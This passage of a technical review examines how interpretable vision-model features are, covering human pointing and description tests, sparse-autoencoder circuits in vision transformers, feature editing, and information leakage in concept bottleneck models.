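Several of the same researchers later measured how much the shortcut raises scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the 2023 test on two of its models, a ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials on ResNet-50 and 53.6% over 1,840 trials on ViT-B/32.

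In 2023, ResNet-50 had looked slightly more interpretable, with 83% against 80%. Measured from the new baselines, it is 23 points up and ViT-B/32 about 26, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. I​t depends on the correction, though. Suppose people recognise the feature in a share $k$ of trials and fall back on the shortcut in the rest. If $b$ is the baseline, their score is $s=k+(1-k)b$, which gives

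$$k=\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

This is 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which is a tie. Raw scores from the old test can't rank models that are only a few points apart.

### Pointing and describing

The 2026 study replaced the forced choice with two tasks that people cannot solve by ruling out a wrong answer. It covered six vision transformers. The small ViT-S and the base-size ViT-B are supervised, meaning that they learned from category labels. DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP are base-size foundation models, which learned from broader data and serve many purposes.

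For each model, the team trained a TopK SAE on the final layer's patches, with 38 active entries per patch. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet groups and selected the three entries that mattered most for classifying it. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different entries per model. They explained each entry with a synthesized image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heat maps showing where in those photographs it is active.

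In the first task, people clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the entry to be active. Let $p$ be the share of the photograph's heat map that is no higher than the clicked spot, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the map's average value. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

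Suppose 70% of the heat map for a wheel entry is below average. A click at the 85th percentile, perhaps on the tyre, scores 0.75, and one at the 35th percentile scores 0.25.

Random clicks would not average 0.5 on every map, although Colin and colleagues treat that score as chance. A random click lands below the average value with probability $p_\mu$. Such clicks score 0.25 on average and the rest score 0.75, so the expected score is $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.40 for the wheel entry. The scale therefore somewhat disadvantages features confined to a small area.

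People who saw no explanation might still score better than they would by clicking at random. The main object is usually near the middle of a photograph, and the study tested entries that matter for classifying photographs, so someone who always clicked on the main object could score well above 0.5. Testing a group given uninformative examples, like the group that exposed the flaw in the old test, would measure how large this effect is.

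In the second task, which covered about 300 entries per vision model, people wrote a short description of each entry and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A CLIP model scored how well each description fitted small crops around the most active spots. Mismatched descriptions average 0.19 on this score, and the best reach about 0.35. A language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same entry were.

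The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the checks in the two tasks. The table gives the median scores, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Pointing | Description fits | Descriptions agree | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
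| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B beat all four foundation models of its size on pointing and on both measures of description. Its pointing lead is large over DINOv2 and SigLIP but less secure over DINOv3 and CLIP, where it depends partly on how the heat maps are made. Rescoring the same clicks with a second kind of map gave ViT-B 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, while ViT-S fell to 69.2.

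The results for the descriptions were more robust. The team rescored them with six other models that compare images and text. Each time, ViT-B ranked first among the base-size models and SigLIP ranked last, even when a SigLIP model did the scoring. But the photographs and the choice of entries both came from ImageNet, which may favour models that learned from category labels.

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on how well the descriptions fitted. The differences in confidence are small, but they clearly don't follow the other scores. Many researchers treat DINOv2's features as a prime example of interpretability, and some of that reputation may come from features that seem clear to each person but that different people interpret differently.

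### Locality, capability and six data points

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that go with high scores. The scores did not correlate significantly with how well the models classify images, outline objects or identify which patches belong to the same object. For pointing, the correlations were −0.48, −0.54 and 0.12, respectively.

The study's claim that interpretability and performance are uncorrelated is stronger than six models can support. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.8 can miss the usual threshold for significance. All six correlations with classification and outlining were negative, the strongest being −0.77. Either a real trade-off between capability and interpretability or no relationship could easily produce these results.

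The strongest link was with locality, or how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image. The study measures it on a heat map with $n$ pixels of value $x_i$ as

$$H=\frac{\sqrt n-\sum_i x_i\Big/\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt n-1},$$

which is 0 if the map is uniform and 1 if a single pixel has all the activity. Averaged over each model's features, it correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with how well descriptions fitted and 0.82 with how far they agreed. A feature that is active only on the rim of a wheel gives people something definite to point at and name. One that is active over half a street leaves them guessing what those regions have in common.

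The scoring rule is unlikely to have produced this link, since it is harsher on local features. The display could have produced it, because the study measured locality on the same heat maps that people saw. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among single neurons, in a test without heat maps, and found no reliable one. The most encouraging case is DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features and which scored nearly nine points above DINOv2 on pointing, but the two models also differ in other ways. The study also computed more than thirty correlations over the same six models, so one or two should look significant by chance, though a correlation of 0.99 is hard to explain that way.

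The study's appendix also reports on stability, another condition for a catalogue. The team trained a second SAE for each model and counted an entry as stable if its cosine similarity to some entry in the second dictionary was above 0.5. By this lenient standard, DINOv2 had the highest share of stable entries, at 84%, but people still pointed to its features least accurately.

The more complete dictionaries tended to be harder to understand. The SAE for ViT-B explained 72% of the variance and the one for SigLIP 90%. Across all six models, the rank correlation between variance explained and pointing score was about −0.77. This correlation is no more certain than the others, but it is a reason not to take a high score for understandability as a sign that the dictionary covers the model well.

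### The dimensions behind human judgements

Interpretability also correlated with how closely a model matches human judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one set of judgements, but lower and not significant on another.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used the first of these collections to compare the two vocabularies directly. It contains 4.7 million answers to the question of which of three objects is the odd one out. To get equivalent answers from VGG-16, the team compared its activations for the three images in the layer before the output. They paired the two images with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out.

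They then gave every object a list of non-negative numbers, most of them near zero, and adjusted the lists to predict the answers. If $y_i$ is the list for object $i$, the probability that $i$ and $j$ form the pair when $k$ is the third object is

$$\frac{e^{y_i\cdot y_j}}{e^{y_i\cdot y_j}+e^{y_i\cdot y_k}+e^{y_j\cdot y_k}}.$$

In an invented example, the three dimensions are vehicle, metallic and animal. A car is (2, 1, 0), a bus is (2, 0.5, 0) and a cat is (0, 0, 2). The dot product is 4.5 for the car and bus and zero for the other two pairs, so the cat is the odd one out with a probability of 98%.

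The fitting started with 150 dimensions and removed those that applied to hardly any objects, leaving 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16. These accounted for 83% and 84% of the variance in similarity. Two raters sorted the dimensions into semantic ones (such as "food"), visual ones (such as "round" or "green"), mixtures and unclear cases. Only five of the human dimensions and six of the network's were unclear. Most of the human ones were semantic, while a larger share of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, although it was weaker in CLIP.

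Seventy mostly readable dimensions do not establish that a finite vocabulary can describe a layer of 4,096 neurons, because they account for which objects the network represents as similar but not for the neurons' activations. Broad comparisons between different objects also do little to test whether the dimensions capture fine distinctions between similar ones.

The names are also less accurate than they look. Mahner and colleagues compared a network dimension for animals with its closest human counterpart and found that some animals scored very low on the network dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. Heat maps and generated images had both seemed to confirm the names, and a person who saw only the top images would have written "animal" with some confidence.

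*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks of varied design and found some that many networks share, including ones with semantic content. The study compared these shared dimensions with recordings of human brain activity rather than with people's judgements, so it doesn't show that people could name them.

### What a low score means

People may fail on a feature because it has no description that anyone could use, or because it was displayed badly. Colin and colleagues lean towards the first explanation for the foundation models and suggest that these may have "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to grasp. The hardest channels in Borowski and colleagues' study also fit this explanation, since their top images were very varied or matched no familiar concept, and expertise didn't help.

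Zimmermann and colleagues responded to the second reading in 2023 by saying that they had used the two best and most common kinds of explanation available. Later results suggest that both could be improved. Switching from neurons to directions raised accuracy by nine points in ResNet-50 with the shortcut blocked, and Gu and colleagues found that photographs with low activations helped a model judge features.

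The same display was also used for all six transformers in 2026, and people still pointed less accurately for DINOv2 than for ViT-B, by 15 points. This suggests that the display isn't the only problem, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because nine photographs with heat maps work much better for a local feature than for a diffuse one.

These experiments also gave people very little time to learn. The forced-choice tests used a different neuron in every trial, and trials in the 2024 study took roughly a dozen seconds each, so nobody could practise on one feature until it made sense. People learn to recognise many things they can't describe, and a feature learned this way would count as understood if the standard is prediction. A participant with a dozen seconds to study one of InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, which even Olah and colleagues needed time to understand, would probably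 have marked it as a failure.

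## Whether features combine into the model's decisions

Even if people understand every feature in a catalogue, they also need rules for combining the features to know how the model gets from "wheel" to "car". The car detector in module 4c of InceptionV1 is an early example of such a rule.

### Reading the car circuit

Olah and colleagues found the rule in the weights that connect this neuron to earlier ones. Each earlier neuron has a small grid of weights, one for every position in the area the car detector covers. In simplified form,

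$$\text{car}(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\;b+\sum_{u,v}\big[p_{u,v}\,\text{window}(i+u,j+v)+q_{u,v}\,\text{wheel}(i+u,j+v)\big]+r(i,j)\Big),$$

where the window weights $p$ are large in the top rows of the grid, the wheel weights $q$ are large in the bottom rows, and $r$ is the contribution of all the other neurons.

Weights are good evidence because they are part of the computation. A positive weight means that more wheel activation at that position raises the total, whereas photographs might show only that wheels and the neuron's activation occur together. The size of the effect is slightly uncertain because many of these neurons receive their input through an intermediate step that compresses the channels. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores the zeroing of negative totals in between.

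Olah also said in a talk that people can understand the weights only if they understand the neurons they connect. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the weight between them could represent any of 25 relations.

The term $r$ may matter too. A 5 × 5 grid over the 512 channels of the previous module has 12,800 weights. Suppose that wheels contribute 2.0 to the total and that 400 small weights each contribute 0.1, with random signs. Those 400 contributions typically add up to about 2.0 in either direction, as much as the wheels. For curves, the hand-written circuit showed that the large weights reproduce most of the behaviour, but *Zoom In* reports no such test for cars. The weights leading into the car detector also can't show how much the final label depends on it, because measuring that requires an intervention.

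### Annotating 6,600 features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* attempts to trace the full computation from image patches to label in three vision transformers (DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained on category labels). In these models, the residual stream is a list of numbers for each token that passes from layer to layer, with every processing step adding its result. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on each layer's residual stream and chose settings that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained.

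They first checked whether the SAE entries were easier to interpret than neurons. For each layer, they mixed 640 displays of entries and neurons and rated each one as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not (0), without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen people with no background in the field did the same. Both groups rated the SAE entries clearly higher at every layer. The raters judged whether they could see a pattern, which is easier than predicting where an entry will be active in a new photograph.

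The researchers then annotated 200 entries per layer, 6,600 in total, and cross-checked one another's interpretations. Seeing the most strongly activating patches as well as whole images helped them a lot with the early layers, where an entry may be active on only one patch. One first-layer entry detects L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner fits inside a single patch. Entries for colours and lines dominate the early layers, and entries for objects and their parts become more common later. One entry in the middle of the network is active on the foreheads of many different animals.

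The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Annotators needed considerable effort to recognise some of their entries, such as those for vanishing points and for the narrow space between two objects. This difficulty matters for any account of how features combine, because these layers lie between the ones that detect edges and the ones that detect objects.

The ViT also has curve detectors, which together covered all angles in tests with drawn curves. Its position detectors are entries whose activity depends on where a patch is, whatever it shows. In the early layers, they respond to single rows, columns or patches, and in later layers to broader regions. A transformer has no sliding grid of weights to encode that windows are above wheels, so it needs something like position detectors to represent "above".

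### From features to a circuit

The next step was to find which features produce which. The study estimates the importance of a connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ as

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u-u'),$$

where $m$ is the category's score minus the average score of all categories, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a wheel feature has an activation of 3 and a median of 0. If raising it by 1 raises a freight-car feature by 0.5, and raising that feature by 1 raises the score by 0.4, the connection's importance is 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.6. This estimates how far the score would fall if the wheel feature returned to its median and affected the score only through the freight-car feature.

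The search for a circuit works backwards:

1. In the last layer, keep the $k$ features most important for the category's score.
2. In the layer before, add up the importance of each feature's connections to the features just kept, and keep the $k$ features with the highest totals.
3. Repeat this until the first layer.

Gradients in a vision transformer are noisy, so the researchers also used a correction that removes unreliable parts of the gradient calculation, particularly in attention and normalization.

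With three features per layer, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple is easy to follow. Features for green dominate up to layer 5, features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruits in layer 8, and a feature active only for Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. In a freight-car circuit, features for containers, wheels and graffiti feed the freight-car feature. A single feature can also be traced by using its activation as $m$. One curve detector was built from lines, and the lines from colour contrasts, much as in InceptionV1. A detector for the left side of an object drew on several position detectors.

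### What the scores measure

The study used three measures to evaluate its circuits. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers set features outside it to their median values. Faithfulness is the share of the model's score that the circuit then reproduces:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $G$ is the full set of features and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the circuit 9, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. Necessity is $1-f(G\setminus C)$, the share of the score that disappears when they remove the circuit and keep everything else. (The paper calls this measure completeness, but a circuit can be necessary without accounting for everything the model does.) For causality, the researchers switch off the circuit's features in one layer and measure by what fraction its features in later layers fall.

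| Circuit | Measure | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Faithfulness | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons | Faithfulness | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | Faithfulness | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features | Necessity | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Random features | Necessity | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| Features | Causality | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Random features | Causality | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

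For each of these percentages, the researchers tested circuits of eleven sizes, from no features to all of them, and reported the area under the resulting curve. Random neuron circuits scored almost exactly 25% on faithfulness. A linear scale would give that area if half the neurons reproduced nothing and all of them reproduced everything, so the scale is very probably linear. If so, nine tenths of the area comes from circuits with more than 10% of the features. A method whose circuits reproduced nothing with 2% of the features and everything with 5% would score 96.5%, higher than the ViT's 94.1%. The faithfulness score is therefore almost no evidence about diagrams with three features per layer.

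Features do seem to be better units than neurons for these circuits, but the table probably also overstates the gap. Some of the dictionaries have more than 3,000 entries, so 5% of one is over 150 features, while 5% of a layer's 768 neurons is only 38. And because an SAE activates just a few entries at a time, a small share of its dictionary can include most of what matters in a photograph.

Necessity hardly separates good circuits from bad ones, since removing large numbers of random features also eliminates most of the score. Causality is more informative. A score of about 54% means that, averaged over the sizes, nearly half the activation of the circuit's later features remains when its earlier features are removed, so the rest of the model must be supplying it. A reimplemented older method scored 57.2% on causality for the ViT but only 56.3% on faithfulness. The new method therefore gets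 much closer to the right output but is no better at identifying the steps in between.

The circuits also average each feature over all tokens, which makes the search roughly 200 times faster but discards each feature's position. A circuit can show that windows and wheels both contributed, but it would look much the same if the wheels were above the windows, unless it also included a position detector.

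Finally, some nodes stand for the SAE's reconstruction error. One is in the circuit for the left side of an object, and error terms seem to play a significant role at two steps of the Granny Smith circuit. Such a node can help a circuit reproduce the score, but nobody knows what it represents, so even a faithful circuit can leave gaps in the explanation.

### Editing features

If graffiti contributes to the freight-car score, removing the graffiti feature should make the ViT less likely to mistake graffiti for a freight car. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested this for seven categories with known misleading cues, such as bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. For each category, the researchers found the cue's feature in the circuit of a single photograph and switched it off. The ViT then became better at distinguishing photographs of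 the real object from photographs with only the cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that analyses every training image in a category reached 0.917.

This is better evidence than the faithfulness scores, because the circuit led to a prediction about new photographs that proved correct. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%, but this is a weak check because the seven categories account for only 350 of the 50,000 validation images. The ViT could have become noticeably worse at recognising freight cars with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

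Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, edited features patch by patch. They changed the original activations only along the chosen entries' directions, so the SAE's reconstruction error couldn't affect the outcome. Gu and colleagues later edited activations the same way to make pictures.

In CLIP, suppressing a "blue feathers" feature changed the model's answer for a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. A tropical kingbird without its "yellow feathers" feature became a gray kingbird, and a Canada warbler without the feature for its black necklace became a Wilson's warbler. In DINOv2, suppressing a sand feature on every patch of a beach scene made a patch-labeling classifier change the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. Suppressing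 a car feature also removed a van, so that feature is somewhat broader than its name.

The new labels are what someone who understood the features would expect, which would be hard to explain if "blue feathers" were a bad description. But Stevens and colleagues found the features by hand and present only a few examples, so it isn't clear how often such an edit would work. They also made the edits at layer 11 of 12, with only one transformer layer and a simple classifier remaining, so the experiments show how late features affect a label but reveal little about how earlier features combine into late ones.

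### Circuits made of components

Other recent circuits are made of the model's own components instead of features from a dictionary. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections that a transformer needs to recognise a category. These connections run between MLP blocks and attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between tokens. The researchers copied each photograph and used an image generator to replace the object with plausible background. They then went through the connections one by one, replacing each one's signal with the signal from the copy. If this hardly lowered the category's score, they left the connection out of the circuit.

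On the ViT, circuits with under 10% of the connections kept nearly all the accuracy. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 2,000 connections of the types Żukowska and colleagues allowed, so such a circuit has up to about 200. Similar categories had similar circuits. For example, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. They also found circuits through which words written on a picture mislead CLIP. Weakening these circuits prevented most of the errors, usually with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Editing random connections didn't have this effect.

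Repeated searches for the same category found circuits with an overlap (IoU) of 0.6 to 0.8. At an overlap of 0.6, two circuits of 200 connections share 150. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy. If either of two routes is enough, the search can drop whichever it tests first, but must then keep the other. This explanation is plausible, and it means that the circuit found by a single search may be only one of several that would have been enough.

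Anani, Lorenz and colleagues made the search more stable in *Certified Circuits* (2026). They ran it on 1,000 random subsets of the example images and kept only the channels that it selected almost every time. Their standard settings guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one image would not change which channels are kept. In a ResNet-101, the stable circuits used 34% of the channels and correctly classified 95% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network.

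The circuits outscored the full network largely because each was tested only on images of its own category. A "crocodile" circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the stable circuits 94%, so the circuits clearly weren't reproducing the network's decisions. Anani and colleagues do show that the unstable channels often respond to misleading cues, such as wrists in photographs of digital watches. But a circuit that explains the network should also reproduce its mistakes, and should reject images of other categories. Żukowska and colleagues also used only the target category in their main accuracy test, though they found that two circuits combined could tell their two categories apart.

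### Logic, sums and arrangement

Some of these circuits do resemble yes-or-no statements combined by logic. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right along two separate pathways, which later join in neurons that respond to both. They call this "unioning over cases", and it amounts to an OR. The pathways also inhibit each other, which works like a NOT. If the two signals are $l$ and $r$, a simplified version is

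$$\max(0,\,l-r)+\max(0,\,r-l)=|l-r|.$$

This is 1 if exactly one signal is 1, and 0 if both are, so it behaves like an exclusive OR. But with $l=1$ and $r=0.6$ it gives 0.4, which can't be explained by treating "left" and "right" as simply true or false. The real circuit is even more complicated, because signals for parts of heads also reach the later neurons by more direct routes.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* found a similar union among SAE features. Features for animals facing left and animals facing right in module 4b both feed an animal-face feature in 4c, which contributes to features for white fur and dogs' legs. This is only one example, but it shows the pattern isn't confined to single neurons.

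Interventions can distinguish a logical rule from a graded sum if researchers remove two features separately and then together. With both features at 1, three simple rules for a car score give:

| Rule | Both present | No windows | No wheels | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: $\max(0,\,\text{windows}+\text{wheels}-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR: $\min(1,\,\text{windows}+\text{wheels})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
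| Sum: $(\text{windows}+\text{wheels})/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The edits to birds and freight cars each removed one feature, so they can't show which rule applies. The importance formula can't show this either, because it relies on slopes. For the AND, it gives each feature an importance of 1, a total of 2, although removing both lowers the score by only 1. For the OR, the slopes are zero when both features are present, so it gives each an importance of 0. It is exactly right only for the sum. Interactions between features make a rule an AND or an OR, and the residual replacement study leaves them for later work.

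A model's final step is closer to a sum in any case, since each category's score is a weighted total. Graffiti can therefore raise the freight-car score without being required. The model's answer also depends on the other categories' scores. The edit changed the answer from blue jay to nutcracker because nutcracker then had the highest score, and with a different list of species the same edit might have left the answer unchanged. A rule for "blue jay" that mentions only the jay's own features would not account for this.

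Arrangement needs a richer kind of logic. "There are windows" and "there are wheels" are statements about one thing each, while "the windows are above the wheels" relates two. A convolutional network can handle this with the position of its weights, as the car detector does. In a transformer, attention has to bring the two together. An attention head computes a new value for patch $i$ as

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

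where $v_j$ is the information from patch $j$ and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on how well the contents of the two patches match. The features of one patch thus determine how much those of another count, which neither a fixed sum nor a list of features present in the image can express.

Current methods mostly leave out this part of the computation. The residual replacement model skips attention and captures its effects only through slopes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fixes the attention weights at their values for each input. This makes the model behave linearly around that input, so its features are much easier to trace. The resulting graph can show that information about wheels reached a patch with windows, but not why the model attended to the wheels.

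## What is lost when decisions must pass through named concepts

A circuit can show that a graffiti feature contributes to the answer "freight car", but unnamed features may also contribute. A more direct test is to build a classifier that uses only a fixed list of named concepts and measure how much accuracy it loses.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the standard design. A network $g$ turns the image $x$ into scores for $k$ concepts, such as "black wing", and a second network $f$ predicts the category from those scores alone:

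$$\hat y=f(g(x)).$$

People choose the concepts beforehand and label the training images with them. Anyone can then correct a wrong concept score and see how the model's answer changes.

The main test used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds. When Koh and colleagues trained the two parts of the bottleneck model separately, with $f$ learning from the true concept labels, it identified 76.0%. Training both parts together raised this to 80.1%, because the concept scores could then also be adjusted to reduce species errors.

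On knee x-rays, a model that graded arthritis from ten clinical concepts was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. But this is an easier case than classifying birds, because radiologists use those same concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts nearly define it.

### Concepts from language models and autoencoders

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many later versions ask a language model for a list of concepts. These lists can include concepts that a photograph can't show, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) took the concepts from the classifier itself. They trained an SAE on its activations and had GPT-4.1 name each entry from ten images that activate it and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then marked each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000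 images. The team used these labels to train a new layer to predict the concepts and a final layer to choose the category.

To make the comparison fair, the methods were limited in how many concepts could contribute much to a decision. A concept's contribution to a category is its score times its weight. The limit applies to the number of largest contributions needed to make up 95% of the total size of all contributions. The table gives accuracy when that number averages five.

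| Model | Source of concepts | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted classifier | none | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| Label-free bottleneck | language model | 58.1% | 62.2% |
| Bottleneck with detector-made labels | language model | 69.1% | too costly |
| Bottleneck on a CLIP transformer | SAE on CLIP | 48.1% | 60.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | SAE on the classifier | 73.7% | 72.2% |

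In the last row, the loss was 3 points on birds with a list of 278 concepts, and 4 points on ImageNet with 2,648. On skin lesions, where the list had only 73 concepts, the loss was nearly 7 points. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports that accuracy, averaged over CUB and two sets of small photographs, nearly stops rising at 300 concepts and is still reasonable at 50.

Taken at face value, these results suggest that little is lost when decisions pass through named concepts. A model using a few thousand concepts, about five of which matter for a given category, scores within four points of an ordinary ResNet-50.

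### Scores that carry more than their names

The accuracies of concept bottleneck models on CUB are suspiciously high. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers the true concept labels that people had recorded for each photograph, and the best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds. Bottleneck models, which have to predict the concepts, identify 70% or more.

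Some of this gap comes from noise, since only one crowd worker labelled each photograph. But much of it comes from how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. They took a majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even in a photograph that shows only its head. The voted labels match the original photograph labels about 82% of the time. Koh and colleagues' models matched the voted labels about 97% of the time, which is hardly possible without recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes.

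Researchers call this problem leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $Y$ is the category, $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ is the model's score for it, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose a bottleneck has a single concept, "wheels", and has to distinguish cars, buses and bicycles, which are equally common. They all have wheels, so the true label reveals nothing and a classifier that uses it can only guess. But training could produce these scores (all invented):

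| Category | True label for "wheels" | Score for "wheels" |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0.90 |
| Bus | 1 | 0.95 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0.99 |

Every "has wheels" score is a correct "yes". Yet a final network can identify three equally common categories without error by dividing the scores at 0.92 and 0.97. The score therefore carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits about the category, while the true wheels label carries none because it is the same for every image. Someone who inspects the decision learns only that the model found wheels and concluded "bus". If a person sets the bus's score to 1 to confirm that it has wheels, the answer wrongly changes to "bicycle".

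### Why random words work

De Santis and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues in which random words worked about as well as concepts chosen by people or language models, once there were roughly half as many words as the network has activations at that point.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let $a$ be the list of $n$ activations that an ordinary classifier uses for its decision, so that its category scores are $Wa$. A typical concept layer computes $K$ weighted sums of the same activations, $z=Aa$. If $K$ is at least $n$ and the sums are varied enough, some matrix $B$ undoes the mixing, so that $BA$ is the identity matrix and

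$$Wa=(WB)\,z.$$

The final layer can therefore reproduce the ordinary classifier exactly, whatever the concepts are called. With two activations, for instance, the score for "umbrella" might be $a_1+a_2$ and the score for "Tuesday" $a_1-a_2$. The final layer can then recover $a_1$ as half their sum and $a_2$ as half their difference.

De Santis and colleagues tested random words as concepts for classifying birds. One earlier method assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in photographs of those species. With random words, this method nearly matched the accuracy of the unrestricted classifier while using only one or two concepts per decision. This makes sense because a word that applies only to photographs of one species is another name for that species. When the team removed these assignments, accuracy fell substantially for both random words and real concepts.

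In their own method, real concepts beat random words when three to five concepts contributed to a decision, but the two performed about the same with ten or more. The 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet with a limit of five is therefore better evidence for the concepts than the higher accuracies that looser limits allow. The levelling-off at 300 concepts is also hard to interpret, since 300 scores might be about as many as a classifier needs to recover most of the useful activations.

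### What it costs to stop the leaks

A simple remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a hard bottleneck. In the example with wheels, rounding brings accuracy back down to one third. Saralajew and colleagues tested rounding on birds by training a simple classifier on a standard bottleneck's scores. With separate labels for each photograph, rounding lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%, still far above the 37.5% from the true labels.

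With one set of labels per species, rounding lowered accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%. Yes-or-no answers can also carry a hidden code, because eight of them have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested where information about species enters the concept scores. When they computed each score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels instead of the whole photograph, the accuracy of identifying species from the scores dropped from 72% to 43%, while the accuracy of the concept scores themselves fell only from 95.8% to 90.4%. With labels for each photograph, species could be identified from the patch-based scores with just 25% accuracy.

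On this dataset, the classifier loses about 30 points when its concept scores are kept close to what their names express. That figure doesn't apply to named concepts in general, because CUB's 112 attributes are noisy and leave out much of what distinguishes one bird from another. A longer, better-labelled list might recover a good part of the loss. Saralajew and colleagues also cite Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage can be useful, or even necessary, when the list of concepts is incomplete. That is a reasonable defence of a practical classifier, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the listed concepts are sufficient, because the leaked information is what the list is missing.

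Even the patch-based scores didn't always come from the part of the bird that the concept named. When labels were assigned per species, the patch that determined the score was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network often used the head to predict what the body looked like. Labeling each photograph separately narrowed the gap, to 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

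Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, a variant that stores a list of numbers for each concept in addition to its score. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the new prediction.

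Other audits don't need patches. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels between images before training, so that they no longer reveal anything about the image or its category. If the retrained model still classifies well, the information must have come from something other than the concept labels. In its tests, the label-free bottleneck leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a tree, so that each decision can use only some of them. With random concepts, the tree reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. That is lower than an ordinary bottleneck reaches with random concepts, but guessing would give 10%, so a lot still leaks.

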